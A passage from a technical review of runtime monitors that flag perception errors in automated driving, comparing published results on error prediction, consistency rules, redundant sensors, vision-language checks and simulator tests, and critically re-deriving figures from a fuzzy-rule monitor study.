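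| Errors caught | Correct frames flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

Even at the mildest of these settings, only about 27% of the alarms would be true. The monitor needs little computing time, with the small network taking 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and the statistics less than a millisecond on a fast graphics card. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that the output can support other evidence but should not trigger alarms on its own.

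Using four frames instead of one improved the AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704. Networks trained to predict misses 1.5 seconds ahead did almost as well as those that judged the current frame. This result is more encouraging for takeover requests, which have to come early. But some of this performance may come from errors that last longer than 1.5 seconds, and predicting those gives no extra warning.

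For cameras, Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a network that learns which of the detector's layers to rely on. They compared it with a classifier trained on the detector's confidence scores, using two datasets and two detectors:

| Dataset and detector | AUROC, confidence scores | AUROC, LFA | Errors LFA missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.912 | 21% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.842 | 20% |
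| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 0.805 | 13% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.716 | 3% |

The confidence scores worked much better here than in the lidar test, probably because the classifier could learn from labelled errors instead of applying one fixed rule. On BDD100K, the larger and more varied dataset, the internal features added little to the AUROC.

The monitor in the last row missed only 3% of the errors, at the expense of many false alarms. Keser and Knoll do not report false-alarm rates, but with an AUROC of 0.716, any monitor that catches 97% of the errors must flag at least 26% of the correct frames, and more than half if the trade-off curve has the usual smooth shape. A monitor with a better AUROC can also miss more errors at the threshold its developers chose. On KITTI with DETR, for example, an older method missed only 6% of the errors, fewer than a method with a slightly higher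 AUROC.

In both studies, an alarm applies to the whole frame and does not locate the missed object, so the vehicle can slow down but cannot steer around it. For these monitors, like other monitors tuned on one detector's known errors, developers need new examples each time the detector is retrained.

### Implausible and inconsistent outputs

Some wrong outputs break simple rules of geometry. An object of height H at distance d appears h = f·H/d pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a person 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away appears 85 pixels tall. If the detector reports a pedestrian 300 pixels tall whose feet touch the road 20 metres away, that person would have to be 6 metres tall, so the monitor can flag the detection.

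Other rules compare successive frames. Dario and colleagues describe a monitor by Chen and colleagues that looks for labels that flip and objects that disappear, as well as boxes of abnormal size or position. Kang and colleagues (2018) call their checks *model assertions*. These are small tests that developers write for outputs that are probably wrong, such as a car that is present in one frame, absent from the next and back in the third. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, can express a similar rule exactly:

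always ( reported(o) and near(o) → next ( reported(o) or out-of-view(o) ) )

The rule is that whenever the detector reports a nearby object o, it must report o again in the next frame unless o has left the field of view. A program can check this for a few dozen boxes in far less time than a neural network needs to process one image. Writing the rules is harder, and Dario and colleagues note that it takes expert knowledge of each application.

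Rules that check consistency over time miss steady errors. A car that the detector never reports does not break a rule against objects disappearing, and the ghost object that a tracker followed for 19 seconds in the recordings of Kaul and colleagues would have looked consistent. A tracker can also hide an inconsistency. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* considers a stopped car ahead and a tracker that keeps an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, after which five more misses lead to a crash. A rule that checks only the tracker's output would find nothing wrong during most of those 14 frames. A rule that checks the detector's raw output could react to the first miss, but it would also react to every harmless flicker.

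Recent work applies consistency checks to *vision-language-action models*, which take in camera images, describe their reasoning in words and output a path to drive. *Lost in Fog* (2026) gave such a model clean and disturbed versions of the same images, 1,996 for each kind of disturbance. The check raised an alarm if the stated reasoning changed, and an event counted as unsafe if the planned path moved by more than 5 metres. Under mild noise, the check caught 79% of the unsafe events with a false-alarm rate of 4%. Under severe noise, it caught 63% with a false-alarm rate of 27%, because the path went wrong while the model kept producing coherent explanations. The check cannot yet run during a drive because a car on the road has no clean copy of a disturbed image.

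*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether a model's stated reasoning agrees with its planned path, so it needs no clean copy. Its best monitor still raised many false alarms, and some unsafe paths agreed fully with the reasoning. For example, a model that overlooks a pedestrian can produce plausible reasoning that the road is clear and plan a path that matches it.

### Comparison with another sensor or model

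A steady error can still show up when the network's output is compared with a source that does not share the error. A typical lidar check removes the points that lie on the road surface, groups the rest into clusters and projects each cluster into the camera image. A cluster in the vehicle's path with no matching box suggests a missed object, and a box with no lidar points suggests a false detection. The check uses geometry rather than a neural network, but it needs a second sensor. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that installing a sensor only for monitoring isn't always worth the cost.

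*IVOA* (2019) describes an earlier system that ran a detector on the left and right images of a stereo camera and used differences between the results to locate missed objects. The system could not identify other kinds of error.

A simple obstacle detector does not identify the objects it detects. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser alone can't distinguish the two, and stopping for everything it senses would make the car almost unusable. Perception Simplex, which uses a simple lidar channel, limits the problem by overriding the main system only for critical obstacles.

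Comparing outputs cannot reveal an error that all of them share. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured such errors on images recorded in the driving simulator CARLA. They ran either several detectors on the same 2,000 images or one detector on images from several cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres to either side of the central one. The table shows the missed and ghost objects common to all versions, as a share of all real and reported objects.

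| Number of versions | Different detectors, same camera | Same detector, different cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

A monitor that only looks for disagreement would miss all of these shared errors, so half of the original errors would go undetected with two detectors. If the errors had been independent, both detectors would have been wrong on at most 3.4% of objects, based on their combined error rates. The measured figure is almost three times as high. Detectors of similar design shared more errors, with two members of the YOLO family having 15.6% of errors in common, compared with 7.1% for the most dissimilar pair.

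Adding detector versions also adds disagreements, each of which is a potential alarm. Two detectors disagreed on 18% of objects and five disagreed on 33%, often when the main detector was right. Each extra detector also requires more computation because it has to process every image. The test images were simulated and represented a single type of sensor. A lidar would share fewer blind spots with a camera at night, but fog impairs both.

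### Vision-language models as monitors

A vision-language model can describe things for which an ordinary detector has no category, which makes it attractive as a second check on the detector, but it also makes its own mistakes. In *BetterCheck* (2025), both GPT-4o and the open model MiniCPM-V described traffic scenes very well, but MiniCPM-V more often reported objects that were absent or somewhere else in the image. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) warns that such models can also overlook real traffic objects, and proposes measuring these errors before the model goes into a car.

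Asking a vision-language model whether a situation is safe can fail badly. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested two models on planned paths in simulated scenarios that were new to the monitor. Asked directly, the models recognised about 5% and 39% of the unsafe paths. The study then trained a small scoring component on the models' internal representations and calibrated its threshold on recorded examples, much as Luo and colleagues did for other warning systems. This raised the shares to 90% and 88%. The trained component also cut the false-alarm rate by 44 and 55 percentage points compared with calibration alone. These error rates do not apply to missed objects, because the monitor judged paths rather than detections. The calibration guarantee did not strictly apply either, because frames from the same drive are correlated.

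These models are also slower than the other monitors. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may cause the collision it should prevent. It describes a lighter alternative for robots that reacts in under 100 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds and about 14 metres in a full second. A large model is therefore better suited to slowly changing conditions than to a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

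### Three layers in a runway detector

Every kind of monitor has a blind spot, so combining them seems natural. Dario and colleagues did this in their runway test, an aviation task. They placed an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor behind the ODD monitor and the image-property (OOD) monitor. The OMS monitor compares the network's features with stored value ranges.

On the unaltered test images, the detector alone had a residual hazard (RH) of 0.202. The last two columns of the table show safety gain (SG) and availability cost (AC) as rates.

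| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Errors caught | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

All three monitors together caught about half of the errors and rejected almost four in ten correct outputs. Three independent monitors with the same individual catch rates would have caught 51% of the errors even if each had raised its alarms at random. The nearly additive gains on these images are therefore weaker evidence that the monitors complement each other than Dario and colleagues suggest.

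Only the OMS layer clearly distinguished wrong outputs from right ones. When it was added to the other two layers, 39% of the additional alarms were correct, compared with an error rate of about 20% among the images those two had left unflagged. When the OOD layer was added to the other two, 18% of the additional alarms were correct, the same as for random alarms.

On artificially degraded images, the order often reversed, and the OOD layer caught more errors than the OMS layer. Under strong brightening, the OOD layer caught every error, as it had under noise, while the OMS layer caught 34%. With a medium frosted blur, each layer caught about 16% of the errors and the two together caught 29%, so here they found mostly different errors.

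In dense fog, where the OOD layer rejected nearly every image, the OMS layer flagged 27% of the wrong outputs and 13% of the correct ones. It missed most of the errors, but its alarms gave some indication of which images the detector got wrong.

A road scene is harder in some ways than the test images, which each contained exactly one runway. A street can contain dozens of road users, and a car has to react within a few metres. The figures therefore do not predict how well three layers would work in a car. Even for the runway task, Dario and colleagues judge that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in a safety-critical system.

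## A rule-based monitor tested on real driving images

Weather, light and image quality are easy to describe in words, so an engineer could understand why a monitor based on them raised an alarm. Aniket Salvi, Gereon Weiss and Mario Trapp built such a monitor and tested it on real street images in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025). They scored it on safety gain (SG), residual hazard (RH) and availability cost (AC), the metrics that Guerin and colleagues defined. In the result tables, it has the lowest safety gain of the five monitors in both tests, and for hazardous errors the gain is zero. Yet according to the abstract, it achieved "a better increase in safety" than state-of-the-art monitors while keeping the system available. The paper includes enough figures to trace how the low safety gain arose.

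### How the monitor learns its rules

The monitor never looks at the detector's output. It describes each image by eight values: the weather, the type of scene, the time of day, whether the image is blurry, whether its contrast is low, and numerical scores for brightness, clearness and contrast. It groups similar descriptions into clusters and attaches a rule to each cluster k:

IF o resembles p_k THEN φ_k = a₀ + a₁o₁ + … + a₈o₈

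Here o is the description of the current image, with categories such as "snowy" coded as numbers, and p_k is the centre of the cluster. The result φ_k should be near 1 if the detector is likely to miss something and near 0 if not. The rules are called *fuzzy* because an image can resemble a cluster to any degree between 0 and 1:

μ_k(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p_k‖² / σ_k²)

The number σ_k measures how spread out the cluster is. An image at the centre gets a degree of 1, one at a distance of σ_k gets 0.5, and one at 3σ_k gets 0.1. The monitor averages the results of all the rules, with more weight on the clusters that fit best, and turns the average into a yes-or-no prediction.

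The learning method extends an algorithm by Angelov, Gu and Príncipe, in *Autonomous Learning Multi-Model Systems from Data Streams*. It processes one example at a time:

1. The monitor predicts whether the detector missed something in the image, and then receives the correct answer.
2. If the description is more typical of the data so far than every existing centre, or less typical than every one, it becomes the centre of a new cluster.
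3. If the new centre lies within half a spread of an old one, the two merge, and the merged centre sits halfway between them.
4. Any other description joins the nearest cluster and shifts its centre slightly.
5. The algorithm adjusts the weights a₀ to a₈, mostly in the rules that fit the example best.
6. It deletes rules that contribute too little.

Engineers can therefore keep training the monitor when new images arrive or when they retrain the detector, without starting again.

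The last step may also determine how many clusters there are. In the original algorithm, a rule disappears if its average share of the total weight falls below 0.1. The shares add up to 1, so only about ten rules can survive for long. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp ended up with ten, which may be due more to this threshold than to road conditions if they kept the original setting.

### Ten clusters and an operating domain

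The researchers started with the 10,000 evaluation images of BDD100K. They removed about 1,250 with undefined condition labels and split the rest into 6,127 images for training and 2,626 for validation. The detector was a publicly available YOLOv5 model.

Two of the ten clusters predicted that the detector would miss something. One was centred on a very dark image of a city street on a clear night, with a brightness of 18, and the other on an image of an overcast city street by day, with a brightness of 111. Misses are unsurprising in the dark image, but the second looks like an ordinary street scene. Busy streets may simply contain more objects to miss, and the monitor has no input for the number of road users.

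The researchers used the other eight clusters to write an operational design domain (ODD) in the format of ISO 34503, an international standard for such descriptions. It covers city streets and highways at any time of day, in clear, snowy, overcast or partly cloudy weather. Two extra clauses exclude the unreliable clusters. Each clause specifies a scene and a single set of image values, such as a brightness of 18.167, a contrast of 2.18 and a clearness of 0.12 for the night street. Neither clause gives a range around those values, so an engineer would still have to decide how close to them an image must be to be excluded. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp acknowledge that one example may not represent its cluster well.

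The monitor also received the weather, scene and time of day from the dataset's labels, which a car would not have. In *BDD100K* (2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, a neural network that classified weather and scene was right only about 50% to 60% of the time. Newer models should do better, but any mistakes they made would add to the monitor's own.

### The stopped car ahead

Salvi, Weiss and Trapp then estimated how often a vehicle with this detector would hit a stopped car. They took the scenario from *The missing link* by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), who developed it for a lidar detector in a car travelling at up to 40 km/h. The detector processes 10 frames a second, and the tracker drops a car after nine misses in a row. In the worst case, interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, starting about 20 metres from the stopped car, is enough to cause a crash. That is five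 frames, so a crash requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses.

The estimate for the new detector multiplies three numbers:

miss rate × exposure × crash rate = 0.23185 × 0.0022 × 1 ≈ 0.00051

The miss rate is for single frames in the eight reliable clusters and includes an allowance for sampling error. The exposure assumes one stopped car every 500 metres, with the vehicle travelling 1.11 metres per frame. The crash rate of 1 means that every hazardous miss ends in a crash.

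The bound of 5.1 in 10,000 applies to each frame, so it allows one crash about every 2,000 frames. That is one every 3.3 minutes, or every 2.2 kilometres at 40 km/h. The real vehicle would probably crash far less often, but this argument cannot show that.

The weak point is the miss rate. In the same place, Salay and colleagues used the probability of at least 14 misses during the whole approach, which lasts up to 55 frames. Using the single-frame rate instead looks cautious, since one missed frame is harmless. However, an approach offers 55 chances of a miss, and the answer depends heavily on how the misses fall. If they were independent, a rate of 0.23185 would give:

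- *14 given frames in a row:* about 1.3 in a billion.
- *A run of 14 somewhere in the 55 frames:* about 4 in 100 million.
- *Any 14 of the 55 frames, in a row or not:* about 40%.

The third figure comes from the formula that Salay and colleagues used. It would raise the final bound to about 8.7 in 10,000 per frame, so the single-frame shortcut is less cautious than the original argument. But that formula is pessimistic, because a tracker can bridge 14 scattered misses without losing the car. If misses were independent, the true value would lie between the second and third figures, a range too wide to be useful.

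Real misses are not independent. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) points out that whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. Salay and colleagues likewise warn that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every later frame. If one stopped car in a thousand is of this kind, at least one approach in a thousand is dangerous, which is over 20,000 times the figure for a chance run of 14 misses. We cannot tell how common such cars are from the images that Salvi, Weiss and Trapp used, because each is a single frame from a different video and does not show how long a miss lasted.

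The other assumptions also come from a narrower setting, the clear summer days in a small German city that Salay and colleagues considered. The new ODD adds night, snow and highways, but the calculation keeps the speed of 40 km/h, the 500 metres and the 14 misses. At higher speeds, fewer misses may cause a crash, as Salay and colleagues note for a similar scenario. Snow would have a similar effect because the car needs longer to stop.

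The original result was much lower, at 2.2 in 10 million per frame, and a small sample strongly affected it. The lidar detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of crowded ones. Because there were only 67 crowded frames, the allowance for sampling error raised the crowded-frame rate to 11%. Crowded scenes therefore contributed nearly 90% of the final bound, even though their measured miss rate was lower.

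### Catching missed objects

For the benchmark, Salvi, Weiss and Trapp kept only the 87% of validation images that were inside the ODD. They compared the fuzzy monitor with three standard classifiers trained on the same conditions, and with a random monitor whose output for each image was in effect a coin toss. None of the five used the detector's internal features or its outputs, so the comparison does not cover monitors that do.

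In the first test, an image counted as wrong if the detector missed any object. The last three columns are derived from the published figures and do not appear in the study.

| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | SG + RH | Errors caught | Correct images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2018 | 0.1942 | 0.2357 | 0.396 | 51% | 39% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.1846 | 0.2902 | 0.2082 | 0.475 | 39% | 40% |
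| Decision tree | 0.1935 | 0.2209 | 0.2064 | 0.414 | 47% | 35% |
| Neural network | 0.0327 | 0.4422 | 0.0497 | 0.475 | 7% | 9% |
| Fuzzy | 0.0175 | 0.3968 | 0.0145 | 0.414 | 4% | 2% |

SG and RH should add up to the same total in every row, as they do in the runway tests by Dario and colleagues, but here they add up to three different totals.

The most likely explanation is a mix-up in the number of images. All the totals except the random monitor's fit a count of 1,088 wrong images. Two rows match if that count is divided by 2,291, which is 87% of the validation set, and the other two match if it is divided by the full 2,626. The random monitor's row supports this explanation, because a coin toss should flag wrong and correct images equally often. The published figures make it look better than chance, with 51% of wrong images flagged and 39% of correct ones. If its counts also refer to 2,291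 images, the second figure becomes 49%, close to the first.

The same correction raises the decision tree's false-alarm rate from 35% to 45% and the fuzzy monitor's from 2.5% to 3.2%. With the correction, no monitor clearly beats random alarms. The fuzzy monitor raised 84 alarms, of which 46 were correct. Picking 84 images at random would have caught about 40 errors, and a difference of six could easily be due to chance.

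Salvi, Weiss and Trapp acknowledge that naive Bayes and the decision tree did no better than the random monitor. They connect this with an earlier paper, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and Arlat, 2021), which tested three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than random alarms.

They explain the fuzzy monitor's low safety gain differently, arguing that a well-chosen ODD leaves little hazard for a monitor to remove. That explanation does not fit this test, because the detector still missed something in 47% of the images inside the ODD.

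### Catching hazardous misses

The second test counted only hazardous misperceptions, defined as a missed car in a marked region ahead of the vehicle. The last two columns are again derived, this time with 2,291 images for each monitor.

| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | Hazardous misses caught | Other images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.4311 | 4 of 10 | 50% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.3906 | 5 of 13 | 39% |
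| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.3956 | 3 of 13 | 46% |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.7686 | 11 of 13 | 77% |
| Fuzzy | 0.0 | 0.0050 | 0.0320 | 0 of 13 | 4% |

The fuzzy monitor caught none of the hazardous misses, and all 84 of its alarms were false. Its safety gain was zero, so it did not reduce residual hazard, although Salvi, Weiss and Trapp write that it does so about as well as the other monitors. They also write that it avoids the others' high availability cost, but its availability cost is low because it rarely raises an alarm. A monitor that never raised one would have had the same safety gain and no availability cost.

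The neural network has the highest safety gain, but it flagged 77% of all images. It caught 11 of the 13 hazardous misses, and random alarms at the same rate would have caught about ten. Its results in the two tests are also hard to reconcile. Every alarm is either a caught error or a false alarm, so SG + AC is the share of images flagged, regardless of which errors a test counts. This share is about the same in both tests for the other four monitors, but for the neural network it is 8% in the first and 77% in the second. Either the two tests used different versions of the network or one row contains a mistake.

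Thirteen hazardous images are too few to rank the monitors. Alarms raised at random, as often as the fuzzy monitor raised them, would also have missed all 13 about 60% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the monitor is worse than chance. The result is compatible with a true catch rate of up to about 20%.

The defence that the ODD leaves the monitor little hazard to remove is more convincing here, since only 0.6% of the images inside the ODD contained a hazardous miss. But if the ODD is the reason hazardous misses were so rare, the monitor only added false alarms.

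The ODD excluded about 335 of the 2,626 validation images before the benchmark began, and AC does not count them as lost service. If they are counted along with the fuzzy monitor's 84 alarms, perception is unavailable for 16% of the images instead of 4%. Whether excluding them is worthwhile depends on how often the detector fails on them, which the benchmark did not test.

The hazardous misses inside the ODD were also more common than the researchers expected. They expected the share to stay below the 5.1 in 10,000 from their safety argument, but it was 13 out of 2,291, or about 57 in 10,000. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the safety argument accounts for the rarity of stopped cars, while a missed car in an image may be moving. Even so, the benchmark does not confirm the bound.

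### What the readable rules offer

The rules are more useful to engineers before a drive than to the vehicle during it. Each cluster comes with an example image and a measured miss rate. An engineer can use these to find scenes where the detector performs poorly, then collect more training images of such scenes or restrict the ODD, citing the miss rates as evidence. None of this requires access to the detector's internals.

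Rules that combine several conditions can also keep a system available for more driving, for example by excluding only very dark city streets on clear nights instead of all night driving. In an earlier paper, *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features*, Salvi, Weiß and Trapp (2024) used fuzzy rules in this way for a lane-change assistant. They report a 55% improvement in "scalability", which allowed the assistant to operate in a broader ODD.

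The rules are only partly readable. An engineer can easily understand the example image at the centre of a cluster, but the second half of each rule is a formula with nine weights, which makes 90 weights across all ten rules. The rules also describe associations, not causes, as the overcast street example shows.

Knowing the conditions during a drive can help if the vehicle uses that knowledge to adjust the detector. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* sets a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather or light, using BDD100K and a set of bad-weather images called DAWN. This kept the share of missed objects within a 20% limit in every DAWN weather group, including fog, where a single threshold had exceeded the limit. It also brought the share back within the limit for BDD100K's night images. However, the separate thresholds led to between 1.6 and 117 false detections per image,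 and a car could hardly drive with a rate near the top of that range.

The fuzzy monitor came out of AutoDevSafeOps, a €11.7 million German research project that ended in September 2025. I found no later test of the monitor in the publication lists of Fraunhofer IKS's *AutoDevSafeOps* or the project's final report (Klöss, Bohara and colleagues, 2025, in *MANNHEIM*). The lists do include other work on monitoring, such as a method that combines several sensors to find unfamiliar objects.

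## Tests in simulators and on vehicles

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle reacts to the monitor. Unlike a test on recorded data, a closed-loop test can show whether an alarm came early enough to prevent a crash and what downsides the reaction had.

A monitor can detect a fault too late to help. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested a simulated car with faulty high-level commands, such as one that skips a required checkpoint. A monitor that checked only the car's current state detected 41% of the faults, yet the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. The alarms often came too late to save the mission. A monitor that predicted the next few steps detected 59% of the faults and raised the success rate to 73%. It also intervened less, about 5 times per run instead of 30. These were command faults, but perception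 alarms can also come too late.

### A pedestrian between parked cars

Guerin and colleagues tested a perception monitor in the driving simulator CARLA. A car drives along a city street, and after a few seconds a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car detects pedestrians with YOLOv5, a detector trained on ordinary photographs. An emergency braking system stops the car if the bounding box around a pedestrian overlaps a marked region ahead.

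The researchers ran this scene 53 times, for 220 frames each, and corrupted the camera images with twelve kinds of fault, most at several strengths. The faults were smoke, sun flare, rain, noise, altered contrast, altered brightness, shifted pixels, corrupted rows, two patterns of missing blocks, and missing or shuffled colour channels.

The monitor made two simple checks. It raised an alarm and stopped the car if the image had too little contrast, as in fog or blur, or if the bounding boxes in successive frames were inconsistent. For example, a box that suddenly appeared in front of the car might be a ghost object.

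Guerin and colleagues then scored the same monitor in two ways:

| Scoring | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| By frame (was the detector wrong?) | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| By outcome (did the car crash, and how long did it drive?) | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught 76% of the detector's frame-level errors and flagged about 9% of the correct frames. Crashes fell from 8 in 53 runs without the monitor to 4 with it, but the monitor also cut the car's running time by 80%.

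The losses in availability differ so much because any alarm ended the run. A false alarm at frame 20 counts as one bad frame out of 220 in the first scoring, but in the second the remaining 200 frames are lost. An alarm on a real but harmless error loses just as many frames, although the frame score counts it as a success.

The safety gains differ because most errors had no consequences. The detector was wrong on about 25% of frames, but many of these errors posed no danger to the pedestrian. A monitor that catches fifty wrong frames in one run adds fifty successes to its frame score but can prevent at most one crash.

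The outcome score is lenient because the simulated car stopped within a single frame, so any alarm before the impact would have prevented the crash. In the four remaining crashes, the monitor presumably raised no alarm before the car hit the pedestrian. A real car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so some alarms counted as successes might have come too late on a road.

Keeping the car parked in 80% of the runs, chosen at random, would have lost the same share of running time as using the monitor and avoided about six of the eight crashes, whereas the monitor avoided four. Eight crashes are too few to show that the monitor was worse than chance, but the test provides no evidence that it was better.

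Another problem with the consistency check is that it raises an alarm when a real pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car, because the detector's box appears suddenly. Stopping is the right reaction, but the frame score counts the alarm as false if the detector was correct. Guerin and colleagues designed the experiment to compare scoring methods, and a simple monitor was enough for that.

### What happens when the driving network improves

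The experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, in which a better driving network made the monitored car crash slightly more often, also used CARLA.

The researchers trained one network by trial and error to drive directly from sensor data, and saved copies of it at five stages of training. The lidar monitor, which used no machine learning, grouped points into objects, estimated their relative speed from two successive scans, and braked if the car got too close to one.

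Each version of the network attempted 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random variations. The researchers recorded these trips without the monitor and then replayed them with it. During a replay, the monitor could brake the car only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. With earlier braking allowed, a false alarm could have changed the trip so that the crash never happened.

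The table shows the results in the default traffic:

| Network version | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Training helped overall, since the monitored car crashed about half as often under the fifth version as under the first. But the second version had already achieved that improvement. From the second version to the fifth, the car became safer without the monitor but less safe with it, at all four traffic levels.

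If an engineer measured the monitor's coverage on the second version and assumed it still applied to the fifth, they would predict 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic levels. The measured rate was 0.174, so the prediction would be 39% too low.

The replay method tests whether the monitor can prevent a given crash, but it leaves out most of what the monitor would do on an ordinary drive. With the fifth version in default traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm on 0.6% of safe frames, or about 216 frames an hour at 10 frames per second. In this test, those false alarms could not slow the car or cause a rear-end collision, so the monitor could only make the car safer.

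Terrosi and colleagues also trained only one network, and only once, so they could not measure how often retraining weakens a monitor. They conclude that developers need to assess the network and monitor together after every change, which is far more work than testing each separately.

### Predicting a collision seconds ahead

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) measured how early a monitor can warn. They connected the CARLA simulator to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo processed the simulated sensor data with its own perception software, so the test included its perception errors.

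The monitor reads the messages that Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules exchange. It uses the last five frames, which span a quarter of a second, to estimate the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. It therefore predicts failures of the whole driving system. Any crash counts as a failure, whether bad planning or a missed car caused it, but a missed car that leads to no crash does not.

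The researchers set the alarm threshold for a false-positive rate of 5% per frame and tested the monitor in two kinds of traffic. The figures for safe runs follow from the published precision and recall.

| | Highway with cars cutting in | Intersection without protected turns |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 75 | 132 |
| Runs that ended in a crash | 25 | 99 |
| Dangerous frames flagged | 48.9% | 64.8% |
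| Dangerous frames flagged by the best alternative | 11.1% | 35.0% |
| Crashes with at least one alarm | 25 | 98 |
| Safe runs with at least one alarm | about 42 of 50 | about 26 of 33 |
| Median warning time | 4.2 s | 2.8 s |

On the highway, the gain was 37.8 percentage points over the best alternative, an autoencoder used to detect unusual messages. At the intersection, the gain was 29.8 percentage points over the best alternative, time to collision, which is the distance to another vehicle divided by the closing speed.

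Highway runs lasted about 22 seconds on average, long enough for a modest per-frame false-alarm rate to produce an alarm in most safe runs. If every alarm had stopped the car, as in the pedestrian test, few runs would have finished. The alarms here triggered no reaction, so the study did not measure how many runs a reaction would have interrupted or how many crashes it would have prevented.

Requiring three flagged frames in a row reduced the number of safe runs with an alarm, but only to about 39 on the highway and 18 at the intersection. A stricter threshold, set for a false-positive rate of 1%, left about 4 such runs at the intersection, but the monitor then missed 35 of the 99 crashes.

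The warning times would be long enough to act on, since a car at 50 km/h travels 39 metres in 2.8 seconds, more than twice its braking distance. But the highway median of 4.2 seconds is longer than the three seconds the monitor was trained to predict, so more than half of the highway warnings began in frames the researchers had labelled safe. Since most crash-free runs also triggered an alarm, some of these early warnings were probably false alarms that happened to come before a crash.

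Cheng, Briand and Xie then used the monitor's mistakes to choose new training runs. After six more hours of simulation, the share of dangerous frames it flagged rose to 56.4% on the highway and 75.0% at the intersection. With randomly chosen runs, the same amount of simulation gave 42.6% and 69.5%. Developers could use this method to update a monitor after retraining the driving network, though the study kept Apollo unchanged.

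### Letting a collision warning brake the car

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RiskMonitor, a small neural network that predicts collision risk. Its inputs are the internal signals of an end-to-end planner and the predicted paths of other road users relative to the planned path. When the predicted risk is high, the car brakes to a standstill.

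RiskMonitor reduced the collision rate of the planner UniAD from 63.9% to 23.7% in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that builds new camera images from recordings of real drives. This is much stronger evidence of benefit than a recall figure, because the car avoided collisions in the simulator. However, every scenario was designed to be dangerous, with a vehicle standing in the way or approaching from the front or side. A car that always stopped might also have done well, and the test did not measure how often RiskMonitor would brake on an ordinary drive.

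Xiong and colleagues measured false alarms separately, on recorded drives from nuScenes. They counted an episode as dangerous if the planned path came within a metre of another road user. With one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor detected 34% to 54% of these episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. The 50 minutes of test recordings were too short to measure rates as low as one false alarm per hour, which would be closer to what a usable car needs.

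Between 11% and 21% of the collisions in the recordings involved an object that the planner had not detected. A simpler version of RiskMonitor, which used only the internal signals, still recognised some of these collisions, but at the same false-positive rate it found a smaller share of them than of the collisions with detected objects.

A more informative test would count a monitor's benefits and drawbacks on the same drives. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) does this kind of counting for perception systems without a monitor. It uses 155 CARLA routes that require braking, with three traffic variations each, and counts missed braking, unnecessary hard braking and preventable collisions. Running those routes with and without a monitor would show how much the monitor improves safety and at least part of the resulting reduction in availability.

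### A model car and a Volkswagen

Tests on physical vehicles have so far provided less evidence than the simulations. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on a one-eighth-scale model car of a function monitor, which checks whether redundant perception systems agree. The monitor compared the objects found by a stereo camera with those found by a lidar camera, but only within a safety zone whose size depended on the car's speed and steering angle. Two objects matched if their class, distance, width and height were close enough.

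The researchers set up three scenes:

- *A wooden pedestrian outside the zone, visible only to the lidar camera.* The monitor reported no inconsistency, because the object was not close enough to matter.
- *The same pedestrian inside the zone, again visible only to the lidar camera.* The monitor reported an inconsistency.
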